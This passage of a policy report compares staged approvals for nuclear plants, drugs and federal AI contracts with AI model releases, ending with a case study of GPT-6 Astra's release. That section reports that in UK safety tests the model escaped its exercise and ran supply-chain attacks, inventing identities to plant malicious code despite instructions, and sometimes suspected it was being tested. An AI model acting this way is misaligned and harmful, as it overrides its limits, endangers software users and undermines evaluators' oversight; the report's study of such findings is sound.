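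GSA has added its own contract clause, which mostly governs what happens after the award. GSA issued the clause on 28 September 2026, and it applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model. GSA dropped the June draft's detailed language on neutrality, and contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to design and train the model for accuracy and objectivity.

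The clause does require some disclosures about the model. Contractors must say whether anyone has modified it to meet a foreign government's request or requirements, MeriTalk reports. They must also supply guidance and documentation where compliance depends on how the agency sets the model up, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Most of the fixed deadlines concern later events. The deadlines below come from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

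| Event during the contract | When the contractor must tell the agency |
|---|---|
| It adds or replaces a language model | 30 calendar days beforehand |
| A material change weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes outputs less truthful | Within 7 calendar days |
| The model's provider decides to retire it | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| The contractor materially violates the clause | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
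| An incident affects government data in the model | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

This order is odd from a safety point of view. An agency gets a month's warning of a new model, which may be safer than the old one, but if the seven days run from the change, it may learn of weaker guardrails only afterward. This is possibly because many contractors build on another company's model and cannot announce changes they do not control. They could still arrange for the provider to notify them earlier, and Legal 500 advises contractors to write such duties into their supplier agreements.

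FedScoop reports that, in the meantime, the government may run its own automated assessments of a model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may suspend use of the model at any time. An agency that learns of a problem a week late can therefore stop using the model the day it finds out. GSA's June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problem.

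## Nuclear plants: a preliminary safety report to build, a final one to operate

A company in the United States can start building a nuclear power plant before it has shown that the plant will be safe to run. The government issues a construction permit based on a preliminary safety report, then decides years later, from a final report, whether the plant may operate. The applicant may leave some safety questions open at the first stage. Procurement differs because there is only one decision, the award, and even late documents have to arrive before it.

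The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes both decisions. Before 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission made them.

### The findings at each step

Section 50.34 of the NRC's regulations covers both the preliminary and the final safety analysis report, as NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50* indicates. Section 50.35, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, governs what the preliminary report may leave out. If technical information is missing, the NRC may still issue a construction permit when it finds that:

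- the applicant has described the proposed design and identified its major safety features
- the missing information "can reasonably be left for later consideration", and the applicant will supply it in the final report
- the applicant has described any safety features that still need research, and will carry out a programme reasonably designed to settle the questions about them
- there is reasonable assurance that the applicant will settle those questions satisfactorily by the latest planned completion date, and that it can build and run the plant at the proposed site without undue risk to the public.

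The construction permit does not approve any design feature unless the applicant asks for approval and the NRC includes that approval in the permit. The main design criteria, however, become part of the permit. According to an older NRC document, the agency will want assurance at the operating stage that the plant satisfies them.

For an operating licence, the applicant must submit the complete final report, and the NRC must find that the final design gives reasonable assurance of public safety. According to eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*, from the government's online code of regulations, it must also find that:

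- the builder has substantially completed the plant in line with the permit, the application and the law
- the plant will operate in line with the application and the law
- there is reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public and will comply with the regulations
- the applicant is technically and financially qualified, although electric utilities need not prove the financial part
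- the applicant has met the rules on insurance and liability
- the licence will not harm national security or public health and safety.

The NRC may license a plant with some items unfinished if it limits operation so that they do not endanger anyone. During a hearing, an applicant may also ask to run tests at no more than 1% of full power, and the NRC must then make the same findings for those tests.

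Section 50.35 does not define what an applicant can reasonably leave for later. A sensible test is whether the builder could still act on the missing information when it arrives. A builder can fit a stronger pump in the third year of construction but cannot move the plant away from a city. The regulation fits this test because it makes site suitability part of the first decision.

### The dispute over Fermi 1

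In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from central Detroit. The plant, later known as Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, a fairly new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers were "at best noncommittal" about its safety, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The Commission still issued a provisional construction permit that August, without a public hearing, as the law then allowed.

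Three labour unions objected to the permit. The Commission held hearings in 1957 and confirmed the permit in 1959. It found reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that the company could run a reactor of this general type at the site without undue risk. But it acknowledged that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant quantities of radioactive material. It expected research to establish, before the plant started, whether this one could.

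The Commission was therefore confident that it would get an answer, but not necessarily a favourable one. The current regulation is stricter as written, because it requires the NRC to have reasonable assurance that research will resolve the open questions satisfactorily.

A federal appeals court sided with the unions in 1960, ruling that the Commission had to be as sure of safety when it permitted construction as when it licensed operation. The Supreme Court reversed in June 1961. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure and that the Commission could put off its definitive finding until the second step. The regulation allowed the first finding to rest on incomplete information about a "general type" of reactor. Brennan thought this reasonable because reactor technology was changing quickly and engineers might solve a problem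 during construction. The Commission had also used the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and had repeatedly told the responsible congressional committee about it.

The unions' main fear was that the Commission would not refuse an operating licence once the company had invested heavily in the plant. Brennan replied that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment, as both the company and the government conceded. The company was building at its own risk and might never get a licence. Before it could get one, the safety advisers would have to investigate and report publicly, and the unions could take part in another hearing. If the unions lost, they could go back to court. Once licensed, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

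Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented, believing that the law required the safety finding before construction. When Congress debated the law in 1954, Senator Hubert Humphrey had proposed an amendment to prevent companies from building before they sought safety approval. He withdrew it after the senator managing the bill told him that a construction permit and a licence were "the same thing". Brennan read this exchange as concerning hearings and public notice, not how much evidence of safety the Commission needed. His reading is plausible, but the assurance Humphrey received was broad enough to support Douglas too.

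Douglas's practical argument has lasted better than his reading of the statute. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He reasoned that the owner wants to save its investment, and no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that is useless.

### How money already spent affects the second decision

Brennan's answer is legally sound, but forbidding the regulator to consider the investment does not remove the pressure to approve the plant. Suppose a plant costs $4 billion to build and will then produce electricity worth $5 billion more than its running costs. If the regulator refuses permission before construction, the country forgoes a net gain of $1 billion. If it refuses after construction, the $4 billion is already spent and the country forgoes the full $5 billion. Refusal then costs five times as much, even if the safety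 evidence is identical.

This can matter even when officials reason well. An official who weighs costs against benefits would rationally want stronger evidence of danger before refusing the finished plant. One who applies a pure safety standard should ignore both figures, but "reasonable assurance" is a matter of judgement, and it is hard to be certain that the cost of refusal does not influence a close call.

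Recent American policy strengthens Douglas's point. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that pressed the NRC to consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). A finished plant can deliver those benefits with far less additional spending than an unbuilt one. An agency that counts them will therefore find the finished plant harder to refuse, even if it ignores what the owner has already spent.

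A paper from the NRC's archive offers a good defense of construction permits. It argues that examining plans before a company spends large sums makes officials less likely to license a doubtful project later under pressure from whoever paid for it. The paper accepts Douglas's premise about pressure but reaches a different conclusion. A preliminary review can stop the worst projects while they are still cheap to stop, and it is certainly better than first seeing a design when the plant is complete. It helps less with a project like Fermi 1, where the Commission had chosen to leave the main doubt open.

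The company got its operating licence, and the reactor first ran in 1963. In October 1966, loose metal in the reactor vessel blocked coolant from reaching part of the core, and some of the fuel melted. Operators shut the reactor down, and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity to the surroundings.

The accident does not settle the argument between Brennan and Douglas. Douglas had warned that money already spent would distort the licensing decision, and a blocked coolant channel is not evidence that it did. The absence of a harmful release also does not show that the Commission was right to wait for its answer. To settle the argument, we would need to know whether the Commission would have refused an unbuilt plant on the evidence it had when it licensed this one, and whether a fuller review in 1956 would have found the fault.

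### Tests and criteria agreed before construction

In 1989 the NRC added an alternative to the two-step process, Part 52, to settle issues earlier, according to NRC's *Limited Work Authorizations for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007). Under Part 52, a company can apply for a combined licence, which NRC's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* defines as a construction permit and operating licence in one, with conditions. The company must submit a final safety analysis report at the outset. According to the eCFR, the report must be detailed enough for the NRC to reach a final conclusion on every safety matter it must resolve before licensing. Douglas thought in 1961 that the law already required something close to this.

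The NRC cannot know when it issues a licence whether the company will build the plant it described, so it writes into the licence a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with criteria for passing. eCFR's *Issuance of combined licenses* requires that meeting these criteria be necessary and sufficient for reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, in line with the licence and the law.

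As a hypothetical example, the licence might require a cooling pump to deliver at least 2,000 litres a minute. If the finished pump delivers 1,950, the company can't argue that this is close enough. It has to fix the pump or ask the NRC to change the licence. Criteria like this are less exposed to the pressure that worried Douglas, because the NRC set the number before anyone had spent money on the pump or knew how it would perform.

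The company must notify the NRC at least 270 days before it plans to load fuel. At least 180 days before loading, the NRC publishes a notice, and people the plant may affect have 60 days to request a hearing. eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* requires them to present initial evidence that the plant does not or will not meet a specific criterion, and that the consequences would undermine public safety. The NRC may let the plant run during a hearing if it is satisfied that this would be safe. But the company may not operate the plant until the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria.

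The NRC issued a combined licence for Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, in February 2012, with criteria that the company had to satisfy during construction. On 29 July 2022 the company notified the NRC that it had finished the work on all 398 criteria. The NRC gave its approval on 3 August, and the company began loading fuel in October. Power Magazine's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone* reports that the NRC reviewed each submission and inspected the plant before approving it. The approval came only five days after the final notice, so most of that checking must have taken place earlier, as the company completed each item.

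An agreed list can become outdated. More than ten years passed between the Vogtle 3 licence and the approval to operate, and a danger that engineers discovered in that time might not match any of the 398 criteria. Anyone can petition the NRC to change the licence terms, and the NRC must then decide, before the activity in question begins, whether it needs to act immediately. If it decides that it doesn't, fuel loading goes ahead.

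The NRC has also removed steps from its rule on combined licences. In February 2026, the rule, as given in CustomsMobile's *Issuance of combined licenses*, still required a hearing and a report from the safety advisers before the NRC could issue a licence. The version in force after an April amendment mentions neither. The federal statute calls for a public hearing, according to OpenJurist's *Construction permits and operating licenses*, so the change to the rule may matter less than it appears to.

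### Construction permits in 2026

Companies still use the two-step process, particularly for new designs. On 4 March 2026 the NRC authorised a construction permit for Kemmerer 1 in Wyoming, a fast reactor like Fermi 1. Its developer, TerraPower, had filed a 14,000-page application two years earlier. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the NRC found no safety reason to refuse the permit but stressed that its decision "does not constitute approval of the design".

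TerraPower expects to finish construction by 28 February 2031. Before the plant can run, TerraPower must submit a final safety report that describes it as built, and the NRC must find reasonable assurance that it will operate safely. By then, a great deal of money will depend on the NRC's decision. TerraPower raised more than $500 million from private investors in 2025 alone, and the Department of Energy has offered up to $2 billion towards the project. In 1961 Douglas was worried about a private company's investment, but the government may also have a large stake in this plant, which one of its own agencies must judge.

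The NRC has since issued a construction permit for a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, as World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reported in September. The NRC (2026) says the review took 14 months. In November, it issued a construction permit for four gas-cooled reactors in Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) describes the permit as the first for that type of reactor in nearly 60 years.

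Faster reviews have not changed the basic standard for a permit. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors of any type. Syfert's *Issuance of construction permits* shows that these rules still let an applicant leave out information only if it can reasonably wait for the final report. The executive order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on both construction and operation. The deadline should reduce the time a finished plant stands idle, but it also gives the NRC less time to deal with anything unexpected in the final report.

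### How far an AI model resembles an unfuelled plant

The two-step licence works because a reactor without fuel cannot release radioactive material, however badly the company has designed it. The regulator can therefore wait for the final safety analysis while the company builds the plant. Even after fuel arrives, a test at 1% of full power is much less dangerous than full operation.

An AI developer might similarly argue that training and testing are like construction, and release is like operation. A preliminary risk assessment would then be enough to begin training, and the full safety documentation could wait until release. This argument works well for the earliest work, because building a data centre, collecting training data and running small experiments create few of the dangers that system cards describe.

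The comparison with nuclear plants works less well once training has produced a capable model. A plant's operator announces the date for loading fuel 270 days in advance, but a model's dangerous abilities develop during training, and the developer may discover them only by running the model. Testing can then create the danger it is supposed to measure, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

Containment is also harder to rely on for AI models. Fermi 1's designers enclosed the reactor in a steel shield that could withstand an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, more than any expert witness thought an accident was likely to cause. A developer can isolate a model from the internet but has no comparable way to calculate how much the isolation will withstand. Anyone who steals the weights also gets a working model, even if the developer never planned to release it.

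The nuclear principle is still useful if one applies it to each danger separately.

| Danger | When it can first arise | When the safety analysis should be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse the model | When outsiders get access | Before release |
| Thieves copy the weights | During training, once the model is worth stealing | Before training reaches that point |
| The model acts beyond its authorisation | When the developer runs it with access to tools | Before those runs |

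A developer could therefore reasonably finish analyzing customer misuse while it is still training the model, but it could not justify waiting until release to analyze theft, because the weights might have been exposed for months by then.

Money already spent may also influence an AI developer more than it influences the NRC. The developer judges its own work, as if the power company were also the Commission, so it has every reason to consider its own costs. But it can often retrain a model that fails a test, which is usually much cheaper than rebuilding a reactor. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to develop it, so a developer can resist this pressure.

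The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that fixing the criteria in advance, as Part 52 does, would help for AI releases. But a developer's list would be less complete than the one for Vogtle 3. Engineers know what a pump is for and can specify how well it must work, whereas a model may acquire abilities that nobody planned or wrote a test for. Passing every agreed test would therefore be necessary for release but not sufficient.

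## Medicines: approval before the confirming trial is finished

Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell some drugs for serious illnesses before anyone has shown that the drugs help patients live longer or stay healthier. FDA approves them on early evidence that they will probably help, and the company must run another trial to find out whether they do. Patients take these drugs while that trial is still under way, whereas a new nuclear plant cannot run until the regulator has judged its final safety report.

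Accelerated approval is a weak precedent for an AI developer that wants to release a model first and report on it later. FDA lets a drug company postpone the proof of benefit but not the safety data, and companies have often delivered the promised evidence late.

### What FDA needs before approval

A cancer trial that measures survival can take many years, but doctors can see within months whether a tumour has shrunk. Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. The FDA also accepts some early effects on patients themselves, such as a longer pregnancy, if they are likely to lead to a more important benefit later.

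FDA created the scheme in 1992 for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening conditions and generally improve on existing treatments. In its 2022 case for withdrawing the drug Makena, FDA said these drugs must meet the same standard of evidence as any others. The company needs well-controlled trials, or sometimes a single trial, showing that the drug affects the substitute measure. The extra uncertainty is about the measure, which only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients.

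| What must be ready | When |
|---|---|
| Trial evidence that the drug affects the substitute measure | Before approval |
| Safety data, manufacturing controls and the label | Before approval |
| FDA's terms for the confirming trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date | By the day of approval |
| The company's progress reports on the trial | Every six months after approval |
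| Proof that patients benefit | After approval, when the trial ends |

The U.S. Code's *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions*, which Congress amended in 2022, sets the rules on trial terms. If FDA decides a drug needs no confirming trial, it must publish its reasons.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had one premature baby. Its first maker applied for approval in 2006 with a single trial of 463 women. In that trial, 37% of the women on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo.

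FDA's two main doubts were that the researchers had not designed the trial to show whether the babies were healthier, and that birth before 37 weeks might not be an adequate substitute for measuring their health. In 2006, FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that it was not. FDA accepted the measure only on the third submission, after new research showed that babies born a few weeks early had more health problems than those born at term.

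When the researchers planned the trial, they expected 37% of untreated women to give birth early, the same rate they later found among women taking Makena. The drug may have looked effective only because the placebo group had an unusually high rate of early births.

The FDA approved Makena on 3 February 2011, on condition that the maker complete a larger trial that measured the babies' health directly. That trial enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries and found no benefit.

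| Outcome | First trial, Makena | First trial, placebo | Confirming trial, Makena | Confirming trial, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

In the first trial, the difference in the babies' health was small enough to be due to chance. In the confirming trial, even the effect on early births disappeared. FDA said that if it had seen both trials together, it would not have approved Makena under any procedure.

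The dates below come mainly from FDA's case and from the hearing officer's report, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023).

| Date | Step | Time since approval |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | The confirming trial begins | |
| 3 February 2011 | FDA approves Makena | 0 |
| October 2018 | The last patient makes her final visit | 7 years 8 months |
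| 8 March 2019 | The maker announces the negative result | 8 years 1 month |
| 5 October 2020 | FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 9 years 8 months |
| 18 August 2021 | FDA grants the maker a hearing | 10 years 6 months |
| 17–19 October 2022 | FDA holds the hearing | 11 years 8 months |
| 6 April 2023 | FDA withdraws its approval | 12 years 2 months |

FDA therefore kept Makena on the market for more than 12 years, including just over four after the trial had failed.

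### Why it took so long

The approval slowed the trial because a woman who joined had a one-in-three chance of receiving a placebo, while outside the trial her doctor could prescribe Makena. Most of the trial's 391 American participants enrolled before the approval, and the maker later relied heavily on clinics in Russia and Ukraine. FDA had expected this problem and planned for an international trial from the start.

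The deadline did not force the maker to go faster. *Makena Withdrawal* (Brennan, 2019) reports that FDA required two studies after approval, originally due in 2016 and 2018, and that the dates were later extended by two years. AMAG, which bought Makena in 2014 for $675 million, earned more than $1 billion from it while the trial was running. The company therefore had little financial reason to hurry, though this does not show that it slowed the trial.

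Some of the delay after March 2019 reflected disagreement among doctors. That October, all 16 of FDA's advisers agreed that the trial had failed to confirm a benefit to babies, but only nine voted to withdraw the drug. The other seven, including five of the six practising obstetricians, wanted to keep it on sale while the maker ran a new trial. At the 2022 hearing, a panel with a different makeup voted 14 to 1 against keeping it on sale.

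By then Makena belonged to Covis, which conceded that the trial had not confirmed the benefit. Covis argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk than those in the first trial, and that FDA should keep the drug available for women at high risk. FDA replied that a woman can be more likely to give birth early without being more likely to benefit from the drug. It found no sign in either trial that high-risk women responded better. Covis had identified a small group that seemed to benefit, but only by searching the data afterwards, and such searches often find a favourable group by chance.

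Covis also pointed out that no other drug had approval for this use. One adviser answered that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." FDA argued that Makena's known risks, which included blood clots, were hard to justify without a demonstrated benefit, especially since women could receive up to 20 injections during a pregnancy.

The procedure took up much of the remaining time. FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it, partly because Witten had to settle disputes over documents. FDLI's *The Accelerated Approval Program* counts 241 documents in the case. BioPharma Dive reported that when FDA decided, it refused the maker's request to delay the withdrawal.

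### How often the promised evidence arrives

Makena was an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to the scheme as a whole. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 46 approvals, each for one drug and one use, that had at least five years for the confirming trials.

| What had happened to the approval | Share of 46 |
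|---|---|
| FDA had converted it to full approval | 63% |
| The drug had left the market for that use | 22% |
| The trial was still running, after a median of 6.3 years | 15% |

The last two figures come from AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), and the first is the remainder. The ASCO Post's *Fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs demonstrated benefit within 5 years* reports a less encouraging result. Within five years, only 43% of accelerated approval drugs had been shown in confirming trials to help patients live longer or improve their quality of life.

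These percentages correspond to about 29 full approvals and 20 demonstrated benefits. FDA therefore converted at least nine approvals without proof of benefit from the first five years, presumably because the drugs had improved another substitute measure. Some of these drugs may still help patients. Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) notes that the researchers used only the confirming trials, so they could have missed benefits found in other large studies. But a company can meet its obligation to FDA without showing that its drug benefits patients.

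The best count for drugs of all kinds comes from *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). It covers 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original due date. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late.

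So companies were running late on the trials for about one approval in eight. That figure leaves out trials that had finished late in earlier years. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the two large public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials. Medicaid spent nearly $700 million of that on Makena, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *OIG*.

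The inspector general later reviewed how FDA had decided to approve 24 drugs and found cause for concern in three. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* says FDA approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two have since left the market, and the third's confirming trial is late. Three drugs are too few to prove much, but they suggest FDA should have taken those doubts more seriously.

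### The case for early access

The scheme's supporters accept that some of these drugs will fail. They argue that waiting for certainty would also hurt people, because patients with a serious illness and no good treatment may not live to see the trial's result. Stein made this case for FDA at the Makena hearing, in *Final Closing Summary*, while arguing for the drug's withdrawal.

According to AACR, the time from accelerated to full approval for cancer drugs rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years over the period studied. By the end of that period, a patient could therefore get a successful drug about three and a half years before the proof was complete. The time taken to withdraw a drug that had shown no benefit fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the same period.

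Early approval now makes an effective drug available sooner by about the same length of time that an ineffective one stays on sale. Whether patients benefit overall therefore depends on how many of the drugs work, how much they help, and how much harm the failed ones do. Early approval may well be worth the risk for a cancer with no other treatment. It would be much harder to defend if every failed drug stayed on sale as long as Makena did.

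Early approval can also make it harder to develop better treatments. FDA warned that keeping Makena on the market would probably hinder research on more promising treatments, and that a placebo-controlled trial of Makena itself would not be feasible in the United States.

### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the law in December 2022, partly because some companies had been very slow to begin their confirming trials. More than a year after approval, some had no final trial plan or had not enrolled any patients, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is*. FDA can now require a confirming trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards. It must set the terms of the trial by the day of approval. Companies must report their progress every six months, rather than once a year, which is the general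 rule for promised drug studies.

FDA intends to use the new power in most cases. Its January 2025 draft, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), explains what "underway" means. Broadly, the company must have started enrolling patients, and the trial must have a reasonable completion date and enough progress to make that date believable. OncLive (2025) reports that FDA may make exceptions, for example when the trial depends on a future event. The document was still a draft in May 2026.

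FDA had already refused a drug on similar grounds. In March 2024 it rejected odronextamab, a cancer drug made by Regeneron, because of enrolment in its confirming trials. A Regeneron executive complained that nobody had explained what "well underway" meant, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’*. The complaint was fair, because a company cannot plan a trial around a condition the regulator has not defined.

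The requirement makes sense because patients are more willing to join a trial before they can get the drug from a pharmacy. But it would not have been enough for Makena, whose confirming trial started 15 months before approval and still took nearly eight more years. Requiring most of the trial's 1,708 women to be enrolled before approval might have helped more. The result could then have come much sooner after approval, though women would have waited longer for a drug that many doctors then believed worked.

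### What makes the promise enforceable

Letting evidence follow a decision is reasonable only if someone can ensure that the evidence arrives and act on it when it does. The drug cases suggest four requirements.

The condition should name a particular study, so that everyone can tell whether the company has done it. It should also set a deadline, and the regulator should have to justify any extension, since FDA's original deadlines for Makena had little effect once it had extended them. Progress reports matter because they reveal trouble while there is still time to respond. For example, Makena's maker could have reported early that American women were becoming harder to enrol.

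The regulator also needs to be able to withdraw approval quickly. FDA had the legal power to withdraw Makena's approval, but the drug stayed on sale throughout the dispute, so its owner earned money from each month of delay. Approval could lapse automatically unless the company confirms the benefit by the deadline. This would remove the reward for delay, but it could also take a useful drug away from patients because a trial was late for innocent reasons. A faster hearing is probably the better solution.

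The same requirements show how much promises about AI models differ.

| Requirement | Accelerated approval since 2022 | The EU code's 15-day extension | Google's promise of a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named study or document | A trial on terms that FDA sets | The rest of the Model Report | A model card |
| A deadline | Usually a target completion date | 15 business days | None |
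| Progress reports | Every six months | One interim report | None |
| Power to withdraw | FDA | The European Commission, in serious cases | Google alone |

### Applying this to AI models

The FDA has a good reason to accept some evidence after approval, because nobody can measure five-year survival in less than five years. AI developers rarely have such a reason to delay their safety tests. The EU's code gives 20 business days as an example of enough testing time for most risks, so a developer can usually finish before release. The exception is evidence that comes from use, such as how often customers try to misuse a model and whether the safeguards stop them.

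Even that evidence has to arrive quickly. Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after 42 days, whereas Makena's confirming trial ran for almost nine years. If a developer takes six months to study how people misuse a model but replaces the model after three, the findings will be about a model few people still use. A regulator could set short deadlines and require the developer to check whether the findings also apply to the replacement. Otherwise a developer could escape the condition by releasing the next version.

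Some studies also become harder after release, for much the same reason that Makena's trial did. To find out whether a model helps novices plan an attack, researchers would compare people who have access to it with people who don't. Once anyone can sign up for the model, it is hard to maintain a group without access, so this kind of study should be done before general release.

AI developers also rely on substitute measures. A score on a set of hacking challenges is useful only if it predicts what a model could do in a real attack, and Makena shows how misleading one encouraging result can be. With a drug, a misleading result mainly affects the patients who take it, and a doctor can warn them that the benefit is uncertain, as Liu and colleagues recommend. Victims of an attack carried out with an AI model would not have agreed to the risk, and many would never have used the model.

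Withdrawal also works less well for downloadable models than for drugs. When the FDA withdrew Makena, doctors and pharmacies still had some stock, but it would eventually run out. Copies of a downloadable model do not run out, so a release that relied on the option of withdrawal is unjustified, whatever is found later.

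## GPT-6 Astra: what was known and published at each stage of release

OpenAI warned the public about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities four weeks before it released the model on 3 September 2026, and it published the system card on the day of release. This timing was much better than Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's later steps are harder to defend, because it announced that it would extend access from selected organisations to all paying customers before it could have learned anything from the first group. An important comparison with an older model also did not become public until 25 days after launch.

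### From the August warning to wider access

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also receives this rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of tests. The evidence was still preliminary on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Because it had published the uncertain finding at once, governments and other companies had 25 days' more notice than if it had waited for confirmation.

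The table draws on these statements, the system card and the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Stage in 2026 | Who had access | Main safeguards | What OpenAI had published | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI staff | Monitoring of all Astra agents, and a pause on internal work that did not meet new security rules | A warning that Astra might be Critical for hacking | The confirmed rating, on 1 September |
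| 1 September | Staff and outside testers | Stronger refusals, and a monitor that can stop the model | The rating, some test results and the planned safeguards | The system card, two days later |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations | All of OpenAI's customer safeguards, including refusal to write sample attacks | The system card, a safety overview and the launch announcement | Corrections to the card, and the UK testers' fuller report |
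| "Over the coming days" | ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and customers of the API and two cloud services | The same, with weaker monitoring of some API requests | The same card | The same |
| "In the coming weeks" | Approved security workers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Fewer refusals of defensive hacking work | Test results for this looser version, in the launch card | A UK test on a well-protected network, in December |

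Some outsiders had used Astra before the card was public. In the launch announcement, OpenAI quotes a researcher at Harvey, a legal software company, on how well the model did in Harvey's early tests. Harvey was also a prospective customer, so its trial was closer to a small preview than to a test.

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that on launch day, approved Daybreak members could use Astra for authorised security research. These members were probably a small first group, since OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards for more defenders later.

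OpenAI kept a public log of changes to the card. On 9 September the company removed a comparison chart from the section on how often Astra reasons about the way testers will grade it. On 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. The log is better than Google's practice of replacing figures with a general warning, although it doesn't list the old scores.

### What the UK tests showed, and when OpenAI knew

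The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before release in simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise was very hard and was set up to look as if Astra's earlier attempts had failed and it had an internet connection by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could not harm anyone.

Astra often left the exercise and carried out a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that other people rely on. It invented identities, won the trust of a project's developers with useful contributions, then submitted the malicious code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results AISI published on 28 September. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and none for GPT-5.5.

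OpenAI knew about the attacks by launch day. It described them in the system card and gave a lower figure, 60 of 499 runs, for exercises whose instructions did not mention the internet. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI first edited that part of the card on 9 September. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, had covered the finding by 8 September, so OpenAI cannot have added it in that edit.

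It is less clear whether OpenAI had the 29.2% figure. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at launch, and the higher rate may have come from those experiments or from a different way of counting.

It is also unclear whether the findings reached the people who approved the release before they made their decision. OpenAI's leadership relied on an internal Safeguards Report and a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and the company had already declared on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient. A finding that arrived on 2 September could have gone into the card without affecting the decision.

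The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol matters more than the exact rate. OpenAI had found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, but said it was still confident in releasing Astra because its own tests showed the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. In AISI's tests, Astra completed attacks outside the exercise more than four times as often as Sol. The card's account of those tests gives no figure for Sol, so readers could not see that AISI's comparison favored Sol.

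The result could have an innocent explanation. Sol may have been worse at finishing the attacks it tried. Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated and might have behaved differently if it had thought they were real. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. But the comparison bears directly on OpenAI's reason for releasing the model. If AISI had not finished the comparison by 3 September, OpenAI could have kept access limited for a few more weeks until it was done.

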